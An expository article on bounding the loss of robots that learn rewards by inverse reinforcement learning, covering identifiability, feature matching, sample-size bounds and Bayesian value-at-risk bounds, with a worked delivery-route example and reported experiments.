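# Safe inverse reinforcement learning: bounding the loss from a robot's learned reward when its features may be wrong

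## What has to be bounded, and what the robot has to go on

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program observes how someone acts and infers their goal. The program represents this goal as a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how good it is for that person. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first stated the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Engineers use IRL mostly for tasks whose goal is hard to write down, and driving is the standard example. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of what a driver trades off: following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They write that they can drive competently but do not believe they could confidently specify how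 much weight each factor should get.

A robot that has learned a reward in this way acts on an estimate that will be wrong somewhere. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before anyone lets it near a patient, someone should be able to state a bound on the loss, which is how much worse its lift could be than the best possible one. If the bound is too high, the robot needs more demonstrations. Much of the difficulty is knowing when to trust the bound.

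### States, policies, features and value

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot is, what is around it), a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Every step brings some reward, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average.

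Most of the bounds need one more assumption, that the reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as speed or distance from people, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write φ(s) for the list of features in state s and w for the list of weights. The reward is then R(s) = w·φ(s), where the dot means "multiply each weight by its feature and add up". Abbeel and Ng derive the value of a policy π from this in a few steps:

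value of π = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The weights do not change from step to step, so they factor out of the sum and the average. This leaves μ(π), the policy's feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average.

Most of the later mathematics relies on this formula because it separates the vector μ(π), which depends only on the robot and the world, from w, which contains only the values. Two policies with the same feature expectations are therefore worth the same to anyone who cares only about those features. If the robot flips a coin once at the start to choose between two policies, its feature expectations are the average of the two policies' feature expectations.

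A weighted sum can represent complicated rewards because, as Brown and Niekum note, a feature can itself be a complicated non-linear function of the state. But the robot's list has to include the right features, and a missing one can cause errors that no choice of weights can correct.

### Four routes

For example, a delivery robot must choose one of four routes through a building. Each route is a single choice, so discounting doesn't apply and a route's three feature scores are its feature expectations. Higher scores are better in every column.

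| Route | Speed | Battery saved | Clearance from people | Worth to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.31 |

The human's true weights are 0.4 for speed, 0.1 for battery and 0.5 for clearance. Route B is therefore worth 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.66 to her, and she takes it when she makes the delivery herself. The robot has the three feature columns and her choice of B, but not the weights or the last column.

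### Why behaviour never settles the reward

The robot can infer from her choice that, under the true weights, B is at least as good as each of the other routes. Suppose for now that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Then the weight on clearance can be at most 4/7, or C would score higher than B, and the weight on speed can exceed the weight on clearance by at most 0.25, or A would. D never scores higher than B, since it differs only in having no clearance. The true weights, equal weights of one third each, and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) all meet both conditions. Slightly more than half of all possible weightings do, and seeing her take B again, however many times, would rule out none of them.

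The same thing happens in tasks with many steps. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's exact condition for a policy π to be optimal under a reward R. For every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy, P_a is the same table for an agent that always takes action a, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the value of following the policy from each state. The conditions mean that, from any state, taking action a once and then returning to the policy is no better than following the policy throughout. Each condition is a linear inequality in R, so the rewards that fit the behaviour form a region with flat sides, which always includes R = 0.

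Amin and Singh trace the ambiguity to three causes. First, a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits whatever the human does. This affects practical methods too. The algorithm in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) needs extra constraints and a selection rule to keep a solver from returning such a reward. Second, multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to it in every state, changes no choice in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states therefore express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Third, the observed behaviour may not distinguish two rewards that would lead to different choices in some environments, as with the equal weights and the true weights on the four routes.

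Adding a constant to the reward can change which option a robot prefers when some options take longer than others. For example, an extra point per minute on the road favors slower routes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of how programs learn people's choices of routes and activities, limits the claim that choices stay the same to trips of fixed or otherwise controlled length.

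Tasks with many steps also allow potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ assigns an arbitrary number to every state. Along any path the additions cancel, leaving only −Φ at the starting state. The robot's later actions don't affect that term, so shaping doesn't change how policies compare. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features removes much of this freedom, because a shaped reward is seldom a weighted sum of the same features.

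How much ambiguity remains after unlimited data depends on how the human chooses actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) characterised this ambiguity exactly for the standard models of behaviour in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If the human always acts optimally, every reward that makes the same actions optimal remains possible. If she is only more likely to choose better actions, and the probabilities follow a known formula, far fewer rewards remain possible. In that second case, a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that the remaining rewards differ only by potential shaping, provided the reward depends only on the state and the action.

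A slightly unreliable human is more informative than a perfect one. Suppose she picks each route with probability proportional to exp(β × its worth), where β is her rationality parameter and equals 10. She then takes B about 53% of the time, C 32%, A 13% and D 2%. The logarithm of the odds of B over C, divided by β, is 0.05, which is how much more B is worth to her than C. The same calculation gives 0.14 for B over A and 0.35 for B over D. These three gaps give three equations in the three unknown weights, and the only solution is the true weights. If the robot does not know β, it learns only the product of β and the weights, and needs a rule about the size of the weights to separate them.

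This holds only if her mistakes follow the formula. Skalse and colleagues concede that real demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or noisy in exactly this way.

This ambiguity causes no loss as long as the same action is best under all the surviving rewards. Among the four routes, B is best under all of them, though tied with another route under a few, so a robot that takes B loses nothing whichever weights it has settled on. If route B is closed for repairs, the best route depends on the weights. Under the true weights, C scores 0.61 and A scores 0.52, but under equal weights A scores 0.57 and C scores 0.50. A robot that settled on equal weights would therefore take A and lose 0.09, and it could not have foreseen this loss from its data.

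Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same verdict in general: the ambiguity is usually unproblematic, but too great to guarantee that a learned reward carries over to a new environment. The change in the environment can be small. Suppose a door leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. Behaviour can reveal only the average reward for going through it, so +100 for one room and −100 for the other fits as well as zero for both. Shift the odds to 60–40 and the first reward values the door at 20 while the second still values it at 0. (This needs a reward that depends on where a move ends up. A reward on the state and action alone leaves no such freedom.)

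More varied evidence helps. If the robot sees the human take C on the day B is closed, it can rule out equal weights. Amin and Singh proved that a learner free to design the environments can remove all the ambiguity except scale and constant shifts, with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. That much control is realistic in a maze experiment with mice, but a delivery robot will rarely be allowed to change the building it works in.

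### Fixing the scale of the weights

Rescaling the weights changes the loss but not the human's choices. A robot that takes A instead of B loses 0.66 − 0.52 = 0.14. If all the weights are multiplied by 100, it loses 14. As Brown and Niekum point out, rescaling can make any loss above zero as large or as small as one likes, so a bound is meaningless until the scale is fixed. They use the common rule that the weights' absolute values sum to 1, since a weight is negative when the human dislikes the feature. This rule excludes the all-zero reward but does not resolve the rest of the ambiguity.

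Other papers limit the weights differently, so their numbers can't be compared directly. Abbeel and Ng let the absolute values sum to at most 1, which keeps the reward at each step between −1 and 1. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, require the weight vector to have Euclidean length 1. The vector (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) has length 0.65, so rescaling it to length 1 multiplies every weight by about 1.54 and raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.22. With k features, the two rules can differ by a factor of up to √k.

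Even with the rule fixed, how much a loss matters depends on how much could have been lost. With features between 0 and 1, a policy's value can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. A loss of 0.14 would be negligible in a task where values reach 100. Among the four routes, the best and the worst are only 0.35 apart, so the same loss is 40% of the largest possible loss.

### Distance, shortfall and value loss

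Papers on safe IRL bound three different things, and it is easy to read a bound on one as a bound on another.

A learned reward that is closer to the true one can still produce a larger loss. If the robot learns the weights (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the errors in the three weights add up to a distance of 0.4 from the truth, yet the robot still takes B and loses nothing. If it learns (0.35, 0.05, 0.6) instead, the distance is only 0.2, but the robot takes C and loses 0.05. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains that this mismatch has no limit unless the scale of the rewards is fixed. A reward and a large multiple of it rank all policies identically but can be arbitrarily far apart, while a tiny reward and its negative rank them in opposite order but can be arbitrarily close. A bound on the distance is therefore useful only if someone has also shown how that distance limits the loss.

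Another quantity to bound is the robot's shortfall against the human's own performance, w·μ(human) − w·μ(robot), where w is the human's true reward weights, which the robot doesn't know. Abbeel and Ng prove that their robot's shortfall is small even if the human is far from optimal and the algorithm never recovers her reward.

The value loss compares the robot with the best policy available: the highest w·μ(π) that any policy π achieves, minus w·μ(robot). Papers also call it regret or, like Brown and Niekum, expected value difference. It is never negative, whereas the shortfall is negative whenever the robot outdoes its teacher. The two differ by the human's own loss:

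value loss = shortfall + the human's own value loss

The shortfall and the value loss are equal exactly when the human acts optimally, as she does when she takes B. Suppose that out of habit she takes C instead, which is worth 0.05 less to her. A robot that copies her has a shortfall of zero and a value loss of 0.05. A robot that takes A has a shortfall of 0.09 and a value loss of 0.14. Treating the 0.09 as the full loss assumes that her habitual choice is optimal.

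The shortfall is a reasonable target. Bounding it requires demonstrations but no theory of how far people fall short of their own goals, and the buyer may only want a robot that works as well as the person it replaces. But if she gave her demonstrations through a clumsy remote control, the robot could match them and still perform poorly. The value loss measures how much she could lose, and it is harder to bound because that requires some assumption about how good her choices were.

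### The order of work

To put a number on that loss, the designer first computes a bound from the demonstrations, either over every weighting that the scale allows or, more tightly, over the weightings that the behaviour makes probable. The designer then tests the assumptions behind the bound, above all the assumed link between what the human wants and what she does. The next step is to check the features, because a robot with no measure of clearance could not tell route B from route D, and no bound computed from its features would reflect the difference. If the bound passes these checks, the designer can use it to set a safety margin, which is the value the robot gives up under its best estimate to limit the loss if that estimate is wrong. The designer must still test the finished robot against the human's actual values.

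## Computing a worst-case bound from demonstrations

The simplest bound needs only two vectors, the feature expectations of the human and those of the robot. The designer estimates the human's by summing the discounted features along each demonstration and averaging over demonstrations, and the robot's by simulating its policy. The difference between them is the feature gap, d = μ(human) − μ(robot). Under weights w, the robot's shortfall against the human is w·d. The designer doesn't know w, but the rule about its scale limits how large w·d can be.

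Abbeel and Ng derive the limit from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths:

|w·d| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖d‖₂ ≤ ‖d‖₂

Here ‖·‖₂ is Euclidean length. The second step holds because weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1 form a vector of length at most 1. So if the gap has length at most ε, the robot's value is within ε of the human's under every such weighting, including the true one.

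Brown and Niekum get a tighter bound by looking for the weights that do the most damage. The shortfall w·d adds up each feature's gap times its weight, and the absolute weights must sum to 1. The worst choice puts all of the weight on the feature with the largest gap, so

largest possible shortfall = maxᵢ |dᵢ|

The largest possible shortfall is never more than the Euclidean length of the vector of feature gaps, and it can be much less. For example, if eight features each have a gap of 0.1, the length is 0.28 but the largest possible shortfall is 0.1.

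Suppose the delivery robot takes route B 80% of the time and route A 20%, while the human always takes B. The robot's feature expectations are (0.66, 0.68, 0.60) and the human's are (0.60, 0.70, 0.70), so the gap is (−0.06, 0.02, 0.10). The bound is 0.10, or 0.118 using the gap's Euclidean length. Under the human's true weights, the robot loses 0.4 × (−0.06) + 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.028, because its extra speed makes up for some of the lost clearance.

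The bound of 0.10 comes from the case where the human cares only about clearance, but such a human would have taken route C. Among the weightings that make B the best route, the worst puts 3/7 on battery and 4/7 on clearance, and the robot then loses only 0.066. Brown and Niekum likewise criticize the worst-case bound in general because it uses only feature totals, ignores the choices the human made, and can rest on a reward that is extremely unlikely given those choices.

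It also treats every feature as potentially the only one that matters. In a 2004 driving simulation, Abbeel and Ng trained a controller to copy a driver who deliberately hit other cars. The largest gap they reported between driver and controller was 0.147, for time spent in the middle lane, while the gap in collisions was 0.017. A designer who cared mostly about collisions would learn little from a bound based on the middle-lane gap.

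### Matching the human's features

The bound applies to any policy, including one that an engineer tuned by hand. Abbeel and Ng also give an algorithm that looks for a policy with a small gap. It needs a model of the environment and a planner that finds the best policy for any given weights. Their projection version works like this:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations. Call this point m.
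2. Use the remaining gap as weights, w = μ(human) − m. Stop if its length is at most ε.
3. Find the best policy under these weights and compute its feature expectations.
4. Draw a line from m to the new policy's point, move m to the place on it closest to μ(human), and go back to step 2.

Every point on that line belongs to a mixture of the policies found so far, so the robot can always achieve m.

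In the four-route example, suppose the human always chooses B and the algorithm starts from route A. The gap from A to B is (−0.3, 0.1, 0.5), with length 0.59. Used as weights, this gap penalises speed and strongly favours clearance, so the best route is C. The point closest to B on the line from A to C is a mixture of 52% A and 48% C, which leaves a gap of length 0.27. This gap gives new weights of about (0.03, 0.24, 0.12), which make B the best route. Moving all the way to B closes the gap, and the algorithm stops.

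The final weights, scaled to sum to 1, are 61% for battery, 30% for clearance and 8% for speed, while the true weights are 10%, 50% and 40%. The robot learns the right route but a badly wrong reward. The guarantee still holds because it depends only on the features matching.

The algorithm always stops eventually. Under the weights from step 2, the best policy scores at least as well as the human, so its point lies at least as far in that direction as hers, and the line from the current point towards it passes closer to hers. While the gap exceeds ε, each round multiplies it by at most √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²), where k is the number of features. This factor can be very close to 1. With 8 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the proven upper limit is about 900,000 rounds. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 in the driving simulation. Extra rounds take computing time but require no further demonstrations.

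Their other version, max-margin, chooses weights under which the human outscores every policy found so far by the largest margin. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes these weights as a classifier that distinguishes the human's behaviour from the robot's. The planner then searches for a policy whose behaviour the classifier misclassifies as the human's.

The designer ends up with a list of policies. For any weighting of bounded size, at least one of them comes within ε of the human, so the designer can inspect them and pick one, as Abbeel and Ng did for the driving styles. The designer can instead deploy the mixture without inspecting the policies, but the mixture is guaranteed to come within ε only on average over many runs. For example, a mixture of a reckless policy and a timid one can match the features of someone who always drives sensibly.

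### Doing better than the human

Matching features limits the robot in both directions. If the human performs badly, the robot does almost as badly. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove the upper limit by treating the problem as a game. The robot picks a policy, possibly a mixture, and an opponent then picks the weights that make it look worst compared with the human:

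v* = max over policies π, min over weights w, of [w·μ(π) − w·μ(human)]

The opponent's weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, so its best reply is to put all the weight on the feature where the policy's margin over the human is smallest. Therefore v* is the largest margin by which a policy can beat the human on every feature at once.

This margin is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has the same value if the opponent chooses the weights first, and the best policy for those weights does at least as well as the human.

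Suppose the human takes A on half of her deliveries and C on the other half, so her feature expectations are (0.55, 0.45, 0.60). Route B beats these by 0.05, 0.25 and 0.10, which guarantees a margin of 0.05. Taking A on one delivery in sixteen and B on the rest gives up some clearance for speed and raises the guaranteed margin to 0.069, the highest possible. Under her true weights, this policy is worth 0.651, compared with 0.565 for her own mixture of routes or a robot that copies it.

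Syed and Schapire find the policy with a method called multiplicative weights. All features start with equal weight. In each round, the planner computes the best policy for the current weights, and the algorithm then lowers the weight on features where that policy did well relative to the human. After the last round, the robot picks one round's policy uniformly at random. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of k, whereas the projection algorithm's grows with k log k.

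The robot can improve on the human because the designer knows the sign of each feature's weight. Non-negative weights mean that more of a feature is never worse, so the designer must already know that clearance is good and collisions are bad. If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature reduces v* to zero, and the robot goes back to copying the human.

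Their small driving experiment shows how much the signs can contribute. One demonstrator drove fast and ignored collisions, with 1.1 per second. The projection algorithm reproduced that rate, while the game-based method drove equally fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection algorithm copied this behaviour, but the game-based method drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. The safe behaviour came from the designer's features, since nothing in the demonstrations favoured it. If the designer had a sign wrong, the same method could make the robot worse than its demonstrator.

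### How many demonstrations the estimate needs

So far μ(human) has been treated as known. In practice the designer has m demonstrations and an average over them. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true mean. The discounted total of a feature lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying it by (1 − γ) brings it into that range. For one feature,

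P(scaled error > τ) ≤ 2 exp(−2τ²m)

The probability that at least one of k features is off by more than τ is at most k times as large. To keep it below δ, set 2k exp(−2τ²m) ≤ δ and solve for m. An error of ε in the original units is τ = (1 − γ)ε after scaling, which gives

m ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2(1 − γ)²ε²)

With 8 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the logarithm term is ln(320), or about 5.77, and the denominator is 0.0002, so the designer needs about 28,800 demonstrations. Each demonstration must also last at least 44 steps, because Abbeel and Ng cut trajectories off only once the remaining discounted features can add no more than ε.

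The number of demonstrations required depends much more on the tolerance ε than on the number of features. Going from 8 features to 16 raises it by only 12%, but halving ε quadruples it. Changing γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 100 if ε stays at 0.1. However, this change also raises the maximum possible value from 10 to 100, so a tolerance of 1% of the maximum requires 28,800 demonstrations in both cases.

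A designer with a fixed set of demonstrations can solve the same formula for ε. With 100 demonstrations in this example, the estimate of each feature could be off by 1.7, on a scale that runs to 10. The robot's shortfall is then, with 95% confidence, at most

maxᵢ |estimated dᵢ| + ε

The error term covers all the features at once and depends only on the human's data, so the bound holds even if the robot chose its policy after seeing those same demonstrations.

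The published theorems require far more demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng require m ≥ 2k ln(2k/δ) / ((1 − γ)²ε²), or about 923,000 in the same example, which is 32 times the plain count. They use half of the tolerance for the algorithm's own error, which multiplies the count by 4, and control the Euclidean length of the estimation error instead of its largest component, which multiplies it by k, here 8. Syed and Schapire avoid the factor of k but allow features from −1 to 1 and give the estimation error only a third of the tolerance. Together these choices multiply the plain count by 36, to about 1,038,000. Their formula gives a smaller number than Abbeel and Ng's only with ten or more features. Syed and Schapire don't claim an advantage for their method here, because they believe the same analysis works for the projection algorithm.

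These counts are sufficient, but experiments suggest that far fewer demonstrations are enough. In the 2004 gridworld tests by Abbeel and Ng, with 64 features and γ = 0.99, a few demonstrations brought the robot close to the expert's performance. Their theorem would require about ten million demonstrations to guarantee a shortfall of at most 1, where values can reach 100. Hoeffding's inequality holds even for a human whose feature totals swing between the extremes from one demonstration to the next, and most people are more consistent. Brown and Niekum call the older bounds too loose to be useful in practice, and their own probabilistic bound needs several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations.

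### What newer results change

Recent work reduces the number of demonstrations needed by changing what the robot may do or what it must achieve. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) proves that this number can grow with 1/ε instead of 1/ε² if the learner may give two or more responses and is scored on the best one. At a tolerance of 1%, ignoring constants, that means 100 demonstrations instead of 10,000. The demonstrator need not be optimal, but the learner must know which class of rewards the true one belongs to. The result suits a program that offers several drafts better than a robot that has to commit to one route.

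A robot can also choose a state and ask the human to show what she would do there. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the expected number of demonstrations by the robot's initial uncertainty divided by the least information that a well-chosen question provides. The initial uncertainty grows with the number of states and roughly with the square of the number of actions. In a grid of 81 cells with four actions, this uncertainty covers up to 972 unknowns with three possible values each. Hoeffding's count doesn't depend on the number of states, so active questioning is most useful in small environments, where the human can also answer for any state the robot picks.

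Continuous spaces, such as the positions and speeds of a real robot, make the computation harder. The Hoeffding calculation still applies unchanged because it involves only the features. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) requires a number of demonstrations that grows with k log k / ((1 − γ)²ε²), much like Abbeel and Ng's. But its program must also check the candidate reward at randomly sampled state-action pairs, and the number of pairs grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. Ignoring constants, a tolerance of 0.1 requires about a hundred pairs in two dimensions and a million in six. In the paper's one-dimensional control problem, the method needed far fewer samples than the theory required.

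Their guarantee is also weaker than a bound on loss. It shows that the human's behaviour is nearly optimal under the recovered reward. It also shows that a robot acting on the recovered reward does nearly as well as the human under at least one reward consistent with her behaviour, but this may not be her true reward.

### What the bound assumes

The guarantee requires the human's reward to be a weighted sum of features that the robot also has. Abbeel and Ng note that the guarantee weakens gradually if this is only approximately true, but a large omission can make it useless. For a robot without the clearance column, the bound on the loss from taking route D instead of B would be zero, while the true loss would be 0.35.

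The demonstrations must be full trajectories, since a fragment doesn't give a feature's discounted total. They must also start from the situations the robot will face. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states the matching condition separately for every starting state. Abbeel and Ng match only the average over starting states, so a large shortfall from one unusual start can be missed. The problem is worse when demonstrations cover only a small part of a large state space, because *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (2010) found that learned policies are then highly sensitive to errors in the estimated features.

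The robot's own feature expectations must also be accurate, which requires an accurate model of how its actions affect the world. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to learn that model from the demonstrations, but the number of demonstrations required then grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of states.

When all of this holds, the bound limits the shortfall. It also limits the value loss if the human acts optimally. If she does not, the designer must add an estimate of the human's own loss to the bound.

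## Tightening the bound with a probability distribution over rewards

The delivery robot's worst-case bound of 0.10 comes from a weighting that the human's choice of route B makes unlikely. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, gives each candidate reward a probability and updates it with every choice the robot observes. The designer can then calculate the loss under the rewards that remain probable. Each candidate reward also has its own best policy, so the designer can compare the robot with that policy instead of with the human. This comparison bounds the value loss directly, even if her demonstrations are flawed.

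### From choices to probabilities

The designer starts with a prior, which is the probability of each reward before any data. The likelihood is the probability of the human's actions under each reward. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the products to sum to 1, which gives the posterior.

The likelihood is the formula used earlier for the slightly unreliable human, extended to tasks with many steps:

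P(a in state s, given R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward, under R, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The sum runs over all actions b available in s. The rationality parameter β is 0 for someone who acts at random and very large for someone who almost always picks the best action. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of these probabilities over all observed state-action pairs. Since each pair contributes its own factor, the demonstrations can be fragments, which the worst-case bound can't use because it relies on feature totals.

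Suppose the delivery robot considers only three weightings, each with a prior probability of one third, and assumes β = 10. It sees the human take B once. Then B closes for repairs, and the robot plans to take A.

| Candidate weighting | Probability that she takes B | Posterior | Loss from taking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 51% | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 (the truth) | 0.53 | 45% | 0.09 |
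| Clearance only | 0.05 | 4% | 0.80 |

The loss is at most 0.09 with probability 96%, so its 95% value at risk (VaR), the level it stays at or below with probability at least 95%, is 0.09. The worst-case loss and the 99% VaR are both 0.80. If the robot sees her take B a second time, the probability of "clearance only" falls to 0.3%, and the 99% VaR drops to 0.09.

Real tasks have infinitely many candidate weightings, so Brown and Niekum draw samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the weightings. At each step the program changes the current weights slightly, keeping the sum of their absolute values at 1. It then finds the best policy under the new weights and computes the likelihood of the demonstrations. With a uniform prior, the program moves to the new weights if the likelihood is higher, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new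 likelihood divided by the old one. Over a long walk, the fraction of time spent in any region of weightings approaches that region's posterior probability.

In their grid experiments the walk took 10,000 steps. They discarded the first 100 samples and kept every twentieth one after that, because neighbouring samples are nearly identical. This left about 495 samples. They also removed repeated state-action pairs from the demonstrations, because they had found that a few very frequent pairs could distort the likelihood. Under this rule the delivery robot would learn nothing from seeing her take B a second time.

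### Reading off the bound

Brown and Niekum's procedure takes any policy, whatever its origin, and puts a bound on its loss:

1. Draw N rewards from the posterior.
2. Under each reward, compute the value of the best policy and subtract the value of the robot's policy. The difference is what the human would lose if that reward were the true one.
3. Sort the N losses from smallest to largest.
4. Compute the index k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉, where α is the chosen quantile and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The brackets mean "round up".
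5. Report the k-th smallest loss.

With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, Nα is 950 and the square root is 6.89. The index is 950 + 11.34 − 0.5 = 960.84, so the bound is the 961st smallest loss.

The 950th loss would be the natural estimate of the 95% quantile, but it is about as likely to fall below the true quantile as above it. The number of samples below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution with mean 950 and standard deviation 6.89, and moving up 11 places guards against an unlucky draw. (The formula uses a normal approximation. By the exact binomial count, the 961st loss gives 94% confidence and the 962nd gives 96%.)

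The same reasoning gives a minimum number of samples. With fewer than 59, even the largest loss falls below the true 95% quantile more than 5% of the time, so no 95% confidence bound exists. For the 99% quantile, the minimum is 299. Brown and Niekum's 495 samples are enough for that, but their formula gives the second-largest loss in the set as the bound.

The 95% quantile in such a bound describes uncertainty about what the human wants, while the 95% confidence covers only the error from using a finite number of samples. With 100,000 samples the index is 95,113, so the allowance for sampling error is very small. A larger loss still has a 5% posterior probability, and the bound doesn't limit its size. In the example, the 95% VaR ignores a 4% probability of a loss of 0.80. The calculation also treats the samples as independent, but successive points of a random walk are only approximately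 independent.

### Tests on grids and a simulated road

Brown and Niekum tested the bound in 2017 on 200 random grids of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell had one of eight terrain types, a move went sideways 30% of the time, and the discount factor γ was 0.9. For each grid, they drew random reward weights, computed the optimal policy and used it to generate demonstrations of 100 steps. When they compared the bound with the older theory, they evaluated a policy learned by Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm.

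| Bound (average over 200 grids) | 1 demonstration | 5 | 9 | Share of grids where it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

They calculate that the Hoeffding-style bound of Syed and Schapire needs 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94. A policy's loss on these grids cannot exceed 10, because each cell has a single active feature and the absolute values of the weights sum to 1. The older bound is therefore uninformative at one, five or nine demonstrations, where it always holds only because it is above the largest possible loss.

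The paper's table presents 0.94 as the bound itself, but the text describes the same column as the average amount by which the bound exceeds the true loss. The printed formula also gives about 102 for these settings, not the reported 142.59, and about 11,800 demonstrations, not 23,146. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusion that the VaR bound is far tighter.

The 98% is harder to interpret. It shows that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, as they did in this experiment. The designers drew the true weights at random and gave the robot a uniform prior. They knew the demonstrations were optimal, so they set β to 100. The robot also had exactly the features the reward depended on.

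They also corrupted the optimal policy in a growing number of cells to see whether the bound held for bad policies. With nine demonstrations, the bound still held more than 95% of the time for a policy that was wrong in over three quarters of the cells. With only one, its accuracy fell as the policy got worse, except for the 99% VaR.

The driving test compared the VaR bound with the worst-case bound on three hand-made policies. The robot saw one 100-step demonstration, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never left the road or hit anyone.

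| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | 95% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, aims at cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last, behind the one who aims at other cars. This is because the safe driver prefers one lane, which creates a large gap in the lane features, while even the worst driver spends few time steps in collisions. The VaR bound ranks all three correctly because the demonstrator's individual choices show that she swerves to avoid cars and doesn't mind which lane she is in. A designer could also choose the policy with the smallest bound, which is one way to set a safety margin. The task had no stated true reward, so the test shows whether the three bounds are in the right order but not whether 0.85 was high enough.

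### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

In another grid experiment, the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. With β above 1 and up to 10, the VaR bound was highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound. With β = 50, it often fell below the true loss. A β that high assumes near-perfect choices, so the robot treats each random action as evidence about the reward. Brown and Niekum note that earlier work had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators, so a designer who copied one of those values could easily have gotten a bound that was too low.

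The delivery robot shows both kinds of error. If it assumes β = 1, it learns almost nothing from seeing her take B, each of the three weightings keeps a probability of about a third, and the 95% VaR for taking A is 0.80. If it assumes β = 50, the probability of "clearance only" falls below one in a million and the VaR is 0.09. Suppose she cares only about clearance and her true β is 10. She would then take B by mistake on about one delivery in twenty. If the robot saw one of those deliveries and assumed β = 50, it would be practically certain that it could lose at most 0.09 by taking A, when it would actually lose 0.80.

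No value of β from these experiments is a safe default, because β multiplies Q and its effect therefore depends on the scale of the rewards and on γ. A low β is the cautious choice, but it loosens the bound and requires more demonstrations.

### Deciding when the robot has seen enough

A designer with a bound that shrinks as demonstrations arrive can use it as a stopping rule. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, have the robot stop asking once the 95% VaR of its loss falls below a threshold that the human chooses. They express the loss as a fraction, so that people can set the threshold without knowing the units of reward:

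normalised loss = (value of the best policy − value of the robot's policy) / (value of the best policy − value of acting at random)

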